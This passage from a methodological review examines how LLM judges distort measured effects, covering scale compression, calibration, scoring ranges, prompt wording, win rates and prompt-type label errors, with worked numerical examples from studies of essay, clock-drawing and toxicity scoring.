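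Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, found more uniform compression among 18 open-weight judges that scored 1,000 American school essays from 1 to 6. The typical judge's scores had 0.62 times the spread of the human scores, and 97% of the judges' scores were 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of the human scores. Offsets ranged from 0.49 points too low to 0.28 too high. Kimi K2.6 had almost no offset, at −0.01, but compressed the scale like the rest. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, also found that judges' scores varied less than human scores on nearly every trait examined.

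The human scale is not necessarily the right one. In Rangel and Davalos's data, human scores correlated much more strongly with essay length (0.73) than the judges' scores did (0.42). The judges' scores may be less spread out partly because judges give less credit for length, which could bring them closer to the rubric. Spread is also only a rough guide to slope, because it includes noise.

Some judges hardly use the top of the scale. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), judges rated essays by learners of English. 36% of the human labels were in the top two levels, but none of the five judges in the main comparison gave those levels more than 4.2% of the time. Rounding may account for some of the gap, because nearly half of the human labels were averages halfway between two levels, which Rao and Callison-Burch rounded up.

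Other judges give mostly high scores. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, had four judges score solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. The two GPT-OSS judges, from OpenAI, used most of the scale, but the two Qwen judges, especially the larger one, gave scores mostly near 10. The larger models from each family, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B, were about equally good at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. A correct solution outscored an incorrect one 71% of the time under GPT-OSS-120B and 69% under Qwen3-235B, counting ties as half. The two would therefore often agree on which of two sets of solutions was better, but when most scores are near 10, there is little room for a difference in points.

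In medicine, a judge that avoids extreme scores can hide the cases that matter most. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on clock drawings, a screening test for cognitive impairment scored from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). GPT-5 gave a 1 to nearly 60% of the drawings that clinicians had scored 0. It gave a 5 to 22 of the 100 drawings that deserved a 5 and to 26 of the 100 that deserved a 4, so if a treatment improved drawings from 4 to 5, GPT-5's share of top scores would not rise.

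Errors at the ends of a scale can only be towards the middle, so Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5 with a vision model trained on human-scored drawings. The vision model's scores erred towards the middle on 26% of drawings, and GPT-5's on 34%. Thirty scored examples raised GPT-5's accuracy from 22% to 52% on the best drawings, but only from 35% to 41% on the worst. Removing the medical language from the prompt made GPT-5's scores less accurate overall.

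Zhang and colleagues also counted any score of 3 or below as a sign of impairment and reported each judge's sensitivity and specificity. The slope for yes/no verdicts is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The last column of the table shows the difference that each judge's verdicts would show if impairment were truly 20 percentage points more common in one group than another, assuming the same error rates in both groups.

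| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Slope | Reported difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 14 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 8 points |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 5 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 5 points |

All four judges would get the direction right, but GPT-5 would report an effect more than two and a half times as large as Gemini 2.5 Pro would. Most of the gap arises because the other three judges were harsher than GPT-5 near the cutoff and classed many more healthy drawings as impaired. Newer judges may do better. In a test by Rangel and Davalos, Claude Fable 5.1 agreed with human essay scores about as well as people agree with each other, but the test used only 50 essays, so the margin of error was wide.

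### Estimating a judge's response function

Specialists in educational testing estimate how raters use a scale with item response models. These treat the quality of each text as an unknown quantity and estimate it together with the habits of the raters. The many-facet Rasch model, which Sunkavalli used, describes the choice between neighbouring scores. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, write it in this form:

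log(probability of score k / probability of score k − 1) = quality − severity − difficulty − step k

In the model, each text has a quality, each judge has a severity and each criterion has a difficulty. Step k is the added difficulty of getting a score of k rather than k − 1. Software searches for the values that best fit all the recorded scores. A judge that scores below the others on the same texts is estimated to be more severe, while low scores from lenient and severe judges alike lower the estimate of a text's quality.

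With one set of steps for all raters, this model can describe a severe judge but not one that compresses the scale more than others do. It also assumes that all raters are equally consistent, which *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) calls potentially unrealistic. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use a more flexible alternative, the graded response model:

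probability of scoring k or higher = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × (quality − threshold k)))

The discrimination, s, measures how sharply the scores respond to quality. Threshold k is the quality at which the judge is equally likely to score below k or to give k or more. On a scale from 1 to 5, the expected score is 1 plus the sum of the probabilities of scoring k or more, for k = 2, 3, 4 and 5. The response function gives the expected score at each level of quality.

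The table applies this to three invented judges, all with s = 2, and a treatment that raises the quality of every reply from 0 to 1.

| Judge | Thresholds for 2, 3, 4, 5 | Before | After | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, evenly centred | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 3.00 | 3.95 | 0.95 |
| G, lenient | −3, −2, −1, 0 | 4.36 | 4.86 | 0.50 |
| H, avoids extremes | −3, −1, 1, 3 | 3.00 | 3.50 | 0.50 |

Judges F and G differ only in severity, with each of G's thresholds 1.5 lower than F's. If scores rose linearly with quality, the raw difference would be the same for both judges. Here G's difference is about half of F's because G's scores are already close to the top of the scale. If the treatment had raised quality from −2 to −1, G's difference would have been 0.96. A difference in severity therefore cancels out only when scores in both conditions are far enough from the ends of the scale.

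Choi and colleagues point out that if a judge only gives scores from 3 to 5, the data contain no information about its lower thresholds. They also fix the typical spread of quality at 1 as a starting assumption, so fitting the model to one judge alone cannot establish whether that judge compresses the scale relative to people. That requires a common reference, such as texts that people have also rated.

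Sachdeva and Boudol compared nine automated judges with human raters on a large collection of social media comments, rated for hate speech on ten items ranging from disrespect to calls for genocide. They fitted one scale to the judges' ratings and compared it with the human scale. The comments fell in nearly the same order on both scales (a correlation of 0.916). But the items on dehumanization, violence and genocide lay much further apart on the judges' scale, which suggests that the judges applied a stricter standard to them. The estimated steps between answer options on these items were also out of order, a sign that some options were not working as distinct levels. The judges nevertheless agreed closely with one another on most items.

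Even after a statistical model accounts for raters' severity, judges and people can err on different texts. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted separate Rasch models to 17 judges and to the human raters of SummEval, then measured how far the ratings of each summary fell from the model's predictions. For expert raters and the larger judges alone, the two groups' estimates of quality correlated at 0.69, but the sizes of the leftover errors correlated at only 0.09. Judges had particular trouble rating whether a summary was consistent with its source, so a correction that works for one criterion may not work for another.

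Sunkavalli's model also fitted poorly, because each judge's scores on the five ENEM competencies moved together more than the model predicted. Sunkavalli therefore checked the severity results against plain averages. The scores may have moved together because of halo, where a general impression influences every sub-score. Halo could make an effect on one quality appear as an effect on several. In the planned comparison, judges appeared to show at least as much halo as trained raters, but in a later check on the same essays and traits, no judge showed more halo than the worse of the two raters. Scoring each competency in a separate call roughly halved the halo.

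### Repeated calls and panels of judges

Averaging several calls to one judge reduces random variation between calls, but every call shares the judge's severity, its slope and its tendency to score that particular text high or low. According to the variance figures for ENEM, the score from a single call to a randomly chosen judge typically differs by about 98 points from the average that all such judges would give the essay. Averaging three calls to the same judge reduces this difference only to 92 points, while averaging one call to each of three judges reduces it to 57.

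Averaging a few calls to a judge gives a stable score. Son and colleagues made 64 calls per solution and found that the average of eight typically differed from the average of all 64 by no more than 5% of the scale. But even with 64 calls, correct solutions outscored incorrect ones only 66% to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In Sunkavalli's audit, much of the variation between calls came from the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, but lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 shifted average scores by no more than 9 points out of 1,000. When measuring an effect, repeating calls mainly helps with the standardized difference, by removing noise from the scores.

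Averaging different judges can remove more error. Some offsets cancel when some judges are lenient and others severe, and errors specific to one judge shrink as the panel grows. Averaging doesn't remove errors the judges share, and the panel's slope is the average of its members' slopes. Eleven of the twelve ENEM judges scored below the human average, so a panel of all twelve would still score 88 points too low. In Rangel and Davalos's study, every judge compressed the scale, and the median score of the best three, the best five or all 17 judges with complete scores never agreed with people better than the best single judge did.

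Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges' shared errors go well beyond compression. They compared three language-model judges with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. On the ratings where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96% of the other judges' verdicts repeated its mistake, about twice the 50% expected if the errors were independent. No panel that took the median verdict was significantly more accurate than the best single judge. Two panels could therefore produce nearly the same effect size and both be wrong.

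### What calibration leaves uncorrected

Offsets are the easiest errors to fix. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's offset from a set of human-scored anchor essays, then subtracted it from the judge's scores on other essays. The root-mean-square error fell from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchor essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Stretching or shrinking the scale as well lowered it to 154, a further improvement too small to distinguish from chance.

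The errors that remain after calibration are large. The human scores have a standard deviation of about 180 points, so giving every essay the average human score would produce an error of about 180. The remaining errors come mainly from disagreement about particular essays, along with error in the human scores. At the 600-point pass mark, calibration cut the share of essays that Nova Lite wrongly failed from 56% to 10% but raised the share it wrongly passed from 1% to 16%, so it still misclassified about a quarter of the essays.

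Calibration worked much better for comparisons across model versions. Calibrating Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 separately, with 100 essays each, reduced the spurious 133-point drop to almost nothing on average. But when one judge scores both conditions, the offset already cancels, so correcting the raw difference requires estimating the slope. Sunkavalli tested the accuracy of individual scores, not of effects.

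Rescaling a judge's scores cannot always undo compression. If a judge gives a 4 to essays that people scored 4, 5 and 6, those essays will still share a score after rescaling. Rangel and Davalos used human-scored essays to redraw the boundaries between a judge's score levels, but even with 400 essays, the best judge agreed with people only about as much as before.

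## How scoring scales and answer formats change it

Teams that use the same judge can still report different effects if they ask it for different kinds of answer. One team may ask for a score from 1 to 5, another for a score from 0 to 100, and a third for the better of two replies. To compare scores from different scales, researchers usually convert them to a common range:

rescaled score = 100 × (score − lowest possible score) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

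If average flattery rises from 2 to 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, the rescaled averages are 25 and 50, a difference of 25 points. Dividing by the maximum would instead give 40 and 60, a difference of 20 points and a ratio of 1.5 rather than 2. The formula also assumes that the judge would put each reply at the same relative position on any scale, so a reply that gets 3 out of 5 would get 50 out of 100. Several experiments in 2026 tested this assumption by changing the scale while keeping the judge and the texts the same.

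### Ranges with unusual limits

In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score its own answers on 13 numerical ranges. The prompt gave the lowest and highest allowed scores but didn't explain what they meant. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, the average rescaled score was 97.4 when the range was 0 to 5, 93.3 when it was 0 to 100, and 88.3 when it was 0.3 to 0.7.

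Odd scoring ranges, such as 0.3 to 0.7, help to show how judges pick numbers, though few evaluators would choose them. On the ordinary range from 0 to 5, GPT-5-mini gave the maximum in 78.9% of cases. On a range from 6.2 to 7.2, it most often gave 7.0, in 58.5% of cases. A 7.0 rescales to 80 out of 100, so many answers that would have had a perfect score on the first range lost 20 points on the second. A range from 1.3 to 2.04 lowered scores much less, because the judge often gave 2.0, which rescales to about 95.

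Changing the scoring range affected some models more than others. By contrast, if a judge treated 7.0 as the top of the range and still gave 6.2 to the worst answers, every effect would shrink by a fifth. Kim and colleagues compared eight models' answers on six of the ranges. On Arena-Hard, the range from 0.74 to 1.48 lowered the average score by 9.8 points compared with the range from 0 to 5, and several of the weaker models lost more than the stronger ones. Some gaps between models therefore grew, but the eight models stayed in the same order on all six ranges.

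Telling the judge what the ends of the range mean helps, especially when answers are clearly right or wrong. Kim and colleagues told the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct, perfect answer and the minimum to a completely incorrect one. Without this instruction, 64.8% of scores on a set of maths problems differed by more than 10 points between the 6.2-to-7.2 range and the 0-to-5 range. The instruction cut this share to 3.2%. On Arena-Hard, it cut the share only from 97.1% to 71.6%, perhaps because a perfect answer to an open-ended request is harder to define. Listing every permitted score helped less.

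Unusual scoring ranges shift some judges' scores much more than others'. On science and maths questions, switching from a range of 0–5 to one of 0.74–1.48 moved 5.3% of Qwen3.7-Plus's scores by more than 10 points, compared with 99.1% of Llama-3.1-8B's. The language of the instructions also affects how many scores shift. When GPT-5-mini judged the same English answers to Arena-Hard with Korean instructions, the share of scores that moved by more than 10 points rose from 28.8% to 53.8%.

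### The meaning of zero

Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested more ordinary scales and compared the results with human ratings. Ten models rated 501 sentences for sentiment (how negative or positive they were) and 521 for toxicity. Each model used four scales and three levels of prompt detail, which made 120 judge designs for each quality. The shortest prompt was a brief instruction, and the longest described each anchor point on the scale and included scoring principles and examples. Ten people rated each sentiment sentence and 15 rated each toxicity sentence, on a scale from 1 to 7.

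Vaugrante and Hagendorff converted all the judges' scores to the 1-to-7 scale and measured each design's bias, the judge's average minus the human average. Ignoring the sign, the bias averaged 0.11 points across all 240 designs, and only 7% of designs were off by more than 0.3. One scale did much worse than the others on toxicity:

| Scale | Average size of bias, sentiment | Average size of bias, toxicity |
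|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

For the same model and level of prompt detail, changing the scoring scale moved a judge's average toxicity score by as much as 0.93 points, or 15.5% of the scale. With the −3 to 3 scale excluded, the largest shift was 0.29 points.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that, when rating toxicity, judges treat 0 on the −3 to 3 scale as "neutral" although it is the midpoint. On the human scale, 1 meant "not at all toxic" and 4 meant "moderately toxic". Converting the judges' scores to the human scale turns −3 into 1 and 0 into 4, so a judge that gives a harmless sentence a 0 has in effect rated it moderately toxic. A judge that did this to one sentence in ten would score 0.3 points too high on average, about the size of the bias in the table. For sentiment, the midpoint is neutral,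 and the −3 to 3 scale did no worse than the 1 to 7 scale. Longer prompts that explained the scale reduced the problem.

In Kim and colleagues' experiments, a scoring range of −5 to 5 changed average quality scores by less than two points out of 100 on all eight sets of tasks. The problem with zero may therefore be limited to qualities such as toxicity and flattery, which can be absent but not negative.

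Vaugrante and Hagendorff also report how often a design choice changes the "direction" of a judge's bias, meaning whether the judge scores above or below people. Changing the scale reversed the direction in 40% of comparisons between designs for sentiment and 53% for toxicity. Changing the model reversed it in 83% for both. None of these is a reversal of an effect, because the study did not compare a treatment with a control. A judge's bias changes direction if its average moves from 0.05 above the human average to 0.05 below. If the scores for a treatment and a control both shift by the same amount, the difference between them stays the same.

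The error on the −3 to 3 scale might not cancel this way. Suppose all the control replies are harmless, with a true toxicity of 1, and a treatment raises half of the replies to 6. The true averages are 1 and 3.5, a difference of 2.5 points. If a judge rated the toxic replies correctly but gave every harmless reply a 0, which converts to 4, the averages would be 4 and 5. The measured effect would be 1 point, which is in the right direction but less than half the true size.

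Changing only the model moved a judge's average score by up to 0.39 points for sentiment and 0.53 for toxicity. Vaugrante and Hagendorff conclude that the choice of model is the main source of variation. For toxicity, however, changing the scale had a larger average effect (0.19 points) than changing the model (0.15). The effect of scale fell to 0.07 when they removed the −3 to 3 scale.

No model was consistently the best judge. For toxicity, GLM-5.3 agreed with people best in four of the 12 combinations of scale and prompt, but came ninth out of ten in two others. Testing candidate judges on a different scale may therefore produce a different winner. Averaging three judges based on different models reduced the bias by 37% for sentiment and 35% for toxicity. Averaging helped here because some models rated too high and others too low, whereas the essay judges in Rangel and Davalos's study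 all compressed the scale.

### Which scale agrees best with people

Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that the average error per sentence was slightly lower on the scales from 0 to 1 and 0 to 100 (0.44 points) than on the two seven-point scales (0.55 points). But Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recommend a scale from 0 to 5 in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*.

Li and colleagues had six judges and 12 graduate students score 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on three scales. They used an intraclass correlation to compare the judges' average score for each item with the students' average. Unlike an ordinary correlation, this measure falls if one group scores higher than the other or spreads its scores more widely. Agreement was 0.853 on the 0 to 5 scale, 0.840 on 0 to 100 and 0.805 on 0 to 10. The best scale depended on the task, and was 0 to 10 for MT-Bench's open-ended questions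 and 0 to 100 for the similarity of two sentences.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they varied different things. Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, such as 3.7 out of 5, so they tested the range of the numbers, not how finely a judge could score. In the other study, the prompts for the seven-point scales called for whole numbers, while the human ratings were averages such as 3.4. Rounding alone would make even a perfect judge miss such averages by about a quarter of a point, so some of the finer scales' advantage comes from avoiding rounding. The trouble with the −3 to 3 scale also made the seven-point scales look worse. On the 1-to-7 scale alone, the average bias was 0.10, compared with 0.07 for 0 to 1 and 0.09 for 0 to 100.

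The poor result for the 0-to-10 scale may come partly from the students, who scored everything again on each scale. Agreement among the six men fell from 0.904 on the 0-to-5 scale to 0.836 on the 0-to-10 scale, while agreement among the six women stayed at 0.93. The judges' agreement with the men also fell further than their agreement with the women. A few inconsistent raters could have caused this, and 12 students are too few to show that the 0-to-10 scale is bad in general.

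In another experiment, Li and colleagues tested whether scores from different scales are interchangeable. The six judges scored 5,497 items on all three scales, and the researchers compared each judge's rescaled scores across scales. Agreement averaged 0.96 for moral choices and 0.95 for toxicity, but only 0.74 for MT-Bench, where Mistral 7B's agreement with itself was 0.48. The judges ran at a temperature of 1, so some of this disagreement comes from ordinary variation between calls rather than from the scale.

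Neither study measured the difference between two conditions, so neither can show which scale gives the most accurate effect size. Agreement differs so little between the 0 to 5 and 0 to 100 scales that using the same one throughout probably matters more than which one is chosen.

A coarse scale can preserve an average effect or hide most of it, depending on where the replies fall between scores. Suppose a treatment raises the quality of every reply by a quarter of a point, and the judge rounds to whole numbers. If the replies are spread evenly between whole numbers, about a quarter of them will move up to the next score, and the average score will also rise by about a quarter of a point. But if nearly all the replies sit just above a rounding boundary, few will cross the next one, and the average score will barely change.

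A fine scale helps only if the judge uses many of its values. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge that scored answers one at a time used only about 20 distinct values and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs.

### More detailed and reworded instructions

In a second experiment, Vaugrante and Hagendorff had the same ten models judge whether Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 600 very difficult exam questions were correct. The judges also saw the correct answers. Their verdicts were right 96.5% of the time on average. This figure may be too high, because the researchers counted a verdict as right whenever at least 90% of the judge designs agreed on it, and decided the other cases by hand.

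Detailed prompts barely changed judging accuracy but did change the kind of errors. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of errors in which the judge accepted a wrong answer. It fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest. Because errors were rare, the effect on a model's overall score was much smaller. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of verdicts and shows how far each judge would overstate or understate the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

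| Judges | Verdicts | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Error in measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten, shortest prompt | 12,000 | 330 | 76 | +2.1 points |
| All ten, longest prompt | 12,000 | 249 | 226 | +0.2 points |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, all prompts | 3,600 | 208 | 6 | +5.6 points |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, all prompts | 3,600 | 65 | 93 | −0.8 points |

The longest prompt lowers the measured accuracy by about two points, while replacing Gemini 3.7 Flash with GPT-5.6 Terra as the judge lowers it by more than six. Gemini 3.7 Flash may be lenient with every model, or it may favour answers from its own family. The experiment cannot separate the two because all the answers came from a Gemini model. The distinction matters because leniency that applies only to Gemini would change the size of Gemini's lead over a rival. Reducing how much a judge reasoned before its verdict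 changed neither accuracy nor leniency.

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) studied what happens to verdicts when only the wording of an instruction changes. Unlike a longer prompt, a rewording adds no information that would explain a different verdict. One pair of instructions was "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" The study tested 25 judges on 880 items and also repeated each instruction unchanged to measure how often a judge's verdict changed without any rewording.

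Rewording the instructions had the largest effect when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. Their ratings matched 18 percentage points less often across two wordings than across two runs of the same wording. Agreement fell by 6 points when judges decided whether a statement was true, 5 when they chose the better of two responses and 3 when they chose the more relevant of two passages. The last two drops were too uncertain to count as practically meaningful once Bellibatlu and colleagues allowed for similarities between models from the same company. The researchers had no independent check that the paired instructions meant the same thing, although they publish all the wordings for readers to inspect.

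Much of the instability in coherence ratings came from the number of options. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the five scores into "high" (4 or 5) and "low" (1 to 3), the loss fell from 18 points to 7. Most ratings that changed on the full scale moved by a single point.

These figures don't show how much rewording changes an effect. If rewording raises some scores and lowers as many others, it acts like random noise. A shift of most scores in the same direction acts like a change in the judge's severity, which cancels out only when both conditions use the same wording.

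The way a team sends texts to the judge can also add noise. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through direct calls and through agent software that sent it items in batches of fifty. It gave an identical prompt the same coherence rating 99.8% of the time with direct calls, but only 68.4% of the time in the agent software, which did not let the researchers set the temperature.

### A possible mechanism inside the model

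In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside five open-weight models, whose internal calculations researchers can inspect and alter. In one case, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. Feldhus and colleagues propose that a model computes the same internal evaluation whatever the format, and that later parts of the network convert it into a rating or a yes/no answer. The inconsistency would then arise mainly in this conversion.

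To find the two stages, the researchers built pairs of prompts that were alike except that one deserved a higher rating. They traced which connections inside the model carried this difference to the output, first when the model gave a rating and then when it gave a verdict on the same texts. They treated the connections common to both formats as the shared evaluation and the rest as specific to one format.

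They then tested whether these parts produce the judgments. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections in a model running on the altered prompt recovered nearly all of the original difference in ratings. Disabling the shared part destroyed the models' ability to judge. In four of the five models, it also damaged factual knowledge less than disabling an equal number of random parts did, in all but one test. In Gemma-3-12B, judgment and knowledge were harder to separate.

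The most direct test moved an evaluation from one format to another. Feldhus and colleagues recorded the activity of the shared part while a model processed a prompt that deserved a 5, then inserted it while the model processed a yes/no question that it would normally answer "no". If the shared part carries the judgment, the answer should change to "yes". In Qwen2.5-7B, this happened in at least 99% of cases on four of the five tasks and in 66% on the fifth. Other models gave much weaker results. Across all 24 combinations with results, the insertion changed more than 90% of answers in six and fewer than 10% in 11.

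Feldhus and colleagues attribute most of these failures to the output stage, which may not be able to use activity recorded in another format. They acknowledge that the evaluation could instead differ between formats in those cases, which would undermine the idea of a single shared evaluation. The results for Qwen2.5-7B support their account well, but the evidence for the other models is mixed. The largest of the five models has 27 billion parameters, and commercial judges may work differently.

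They also tried the reverse, inserting the activity from a positive verdict into a rating prompt. For most combinations of model and task, this raised the model's expected rating, the average of the five possible ratings weighted by their probabilities. But it rarely changed the rating the model actually gave. A change in a judge's internal evaluation can therefore be too small to change a whole-number score.

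### What a win rate measures

Pairwise comparison avoids numerical scales, but a win rate doesn't measure how large a difference is. If the judge always picked the better answer, a gap of 0.2 points on every prompt would give the same 100% win rate as a gap of 5 points.

When the gap varies from prompt to prompt, the win rate depends on the average gap relative to that variation. If the gaps follow a bell curve,

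win rate = Φ(average gap / standard deviation of the gaps)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The table shows how loosely the win rate is tied to the size of the gap.

| Average gap in points | Standard deviation of the gaps | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 84% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 58% |
| 1 | 2 | 69% |
| 1 | 5 | 58% |

A win rate is thus closer to a standardized difference than to a raw one. Noise in the judge's choices adds to the variation and pulls the win rate towards 50%. When the gaps are skewed, one condition can have the higher average while the other wins more comparisons. A prompt that improves 40% of replies by five points and worsens the rest by 0.2 raises the average by 1.88 points but wins only 40% of comparisons.

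A judge that has to choose between two responses will pick a winner even when it would score them almost equally. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the average gap between two sets of responses was 0.19 points on a 10-point scale when GPT-4o-mini scored them separately and 0.36 when GPT-4.1-mini did. Neither difference was statistically significant. When the same judges compared the responses in pairs, they still picked winners, but they often changed their choice on questions where the two scores were nearly equal.

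Forced choices can also reveal real differences that coarse scores hide. The judge in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* tied on 67% of pairs when it scored answers separately but on only 3.9% when it compared them directly. In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores were tied but one answer was better by a reference standard. When the judge compared these pairs directly, it picked a winner in 97.9% of them and was right in 78.5%.

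Fewer ties also mean a larger measured effect if ties count as half a win. Suppose a judge picks the warm reply as more flattering in 80% of the pairs where it names a winner. The warm replies' win rate would be 60% if the judge called ties in 67% of all pairs, and 79% if it called ties in 3.9%. Both rates favor the warm replies, but the lead over 50% is almost three times as large with fewer ties.

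A pairwise judge can also record how strongly it prefers an answer. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) tested a five-point scale, with a strong or weaker preference for either answer and a tie. The scale separates narrow wins from decisive ones, but each judge still has its own threshold for calling a preference strong. Two judges that choose the same winner every time could report very different numbers of decisive wins.

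## How prompt-type labels change it

The staff testing the warm prompt sorted their test prompts into requests for feedback, personal decisions and factual questions before any judge saw a reply. Other evaluators sort prompts into harmful and benign, emotional and factual, or easy and hard, and often have a language model do the sorting. These labels are measurements, so they have errors too. For example, someone who asks whether it is normal to cry at work may want a fact, comfort or both.

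An audit in *BiAxisBias* (2026) shows how uncertain such labels can be. It sorted 200 prompts from a social bias test by type of question, such as what someone believes or which of two outcomes is more likely. Simple rules based on wording gave every prompt a category, but 101 prompts had markers of several categories or of none and still needed manual review.

Hardly any studies measure how errors in prompt labels change an effect. The reasons to take these errors seriously come mostly from arithmetic and from research on misclassified people.

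### Wrong labels mix the types

Suppose there are only two types of prompt, emotional and factual. A share p of the prompts labelled emotional really are emotional, and a share q of those labelled factual really are factual. Each group's average then mixes the two types:

average for prompts labelled emotional = p × E + (1 − p) × F

average for prompts labelled factual = (1 − q) × E + q × F

E and F are the true averages for the two types. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

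observed gap = (p + q − 1) × true gap

The averages can be scores or effects. In the table, the warm prompt raises flattery by 3 points on emotional prompts and by 1 point on factual ones, with p = 0.9 and q = 0.8.

| Label | True effect | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional | 3 | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 |
| Factual | 1 | 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 |
| Gap | 2 | 1.4 |

The observed gap is 0.7 times the true gap, and the ratio of the two effects falls from 3 to 2. Emotional prompts still show the larger effect, as long as p and q add up to more than 1.

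Here p and q are the shares of a labeller's emotional and factual labels that are right, so they depend on how common each type of prompt is. The formula for yes/no verdicts looks similar but uses sensitivity and specificity instead. A labeller might recognise 90% of the prompts of each type. If half the prompts are emotional, p and q are both 0.9 and 80% of the gap remains. If only 100 prompts in 1,000 are emotional, the labeller finds 90 of them but also labels 90 factual prompts as emotional. Then p is 0.5, q is about 0.99, and only 49% of the gap remains.

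The formula assumes that label errors are unrelated to the scores. If the labeller misses mainly the mildly emotional prompts, where the warm prompt has little effect, the remaining "emotional" group consists of the strongest cases. The gap then shrinks less than the formula predicts, and may grow.

Random errors in numeric labels, such as difficulty ratings, weaken a trend in much the same way. In a simulation from *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), random error in the predictor reduced the slope from 0.49 to 0.29. An error that preserved the order and spacing of the values left the slope at 0.49.

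Epidemiologists have a similar rule for studies that put people in the wrong exposure group. *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*, from the European Food Safety Authority, states that such errors tend to shrink an effect if they are equally likely in people with and without the disease. It allows for exceptions, and one can occur when exposure has three levels. *Non-differential measurement error does not always bias diagnostic likelihood ratios* explains that confusing two of the levels can bias their comparisons with the third in either direction.

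This could happen with the staff's three prompt types. Suppose 30% of the prompts labelled as personal decisions are really requests for feedback, and 30% of those labelled as feedback are really personal decisions.

| Label | True effect | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 1 | 1 |
| Personal decisions | 2 | 2.6 |
| Feedback | 4 | 3.4 |

The gap between feedback and personal decisions shrinks from 2 points to 0.8, as the two-type formula predicts. But the gap between personal decisions and factual questions grows from 1 point to 1.6. If the true effect for factual questions had been 2.3, these errors would also have reversed the order of factual questions and personal decisions.

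The clearest measurements of this kind of error come from research that sorts people into groups. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) used language models and older tools to infer the race of 19,998 North Carolina voters, mostly from their names, and compared the results with the voters' self-reported race. In the sample, 73% of Black voters and 20% of White voters were registered Democrats. When Pipal and colleagues treated each tool's best guess as the truth, their estimates of this gap were 36% to 65% too small. The estimate based on Claude Haiku 4.5's labels was 36% too small, even though 89% of those labels were correct.

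Missing labels caused a different error. Haiku answered "Unknown" for about half of the voters, and the Black voters in that group were older than average. White voters were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters, but Haiku's labels overstated the difference by 6 years, and 4.4 years of that error came from the voters it left out. Filling in the missing labels with another tool's guesses nearly eliminated this error but increased the error in the registration gap. An evaluator who drops every prompt that a labeller calls "unclear" runs a similar risk if models respond differently to ambiguous prompts than to clear ones.

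### The mix of prompts

An effect across all prompts is a weighted average of the effects within types:

overall effect = share of type 1 × effect in type 1 + share of type 2 × effect in type 2 + …

If the warm prompt adds 3 points of flattery on emotional prompts and 1 point on factual ones, an even mix gives an overall effect of 2 points. A set with 80% emotional prompts gives 2.6, and one with 20% gives 1.4. Two laboratories could therefore test the same assistant with the same judge and report effects that differ almost twofold. The overall effect always lies between the smallest and largest effects for individual prompt types, so changing the mix can't reverse its direction if the effect has the same direction for every type.

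Real effects vary at least this much between types. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) measured how far judges lowered their scores for a text when the prompt included a low score from an earlier evaluation. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average drop was 0.05 points for code review, 0.28 for creative writing, 0.32 for summaries and 0.34 for factual questions. The study had equal numbers of each type, so the overall drop was 0.25. With no code review, it would have been 0.31. With 70% code review and equal shares of the other three types, it would have been 0.13.

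Moving the boundary between two types can change the effects in both. Suppose the warm prompt adds 3 points on 40 clearly emotional prompts, 2 points on 20 borderline ones and 1 point on 40 clearly factual ones.

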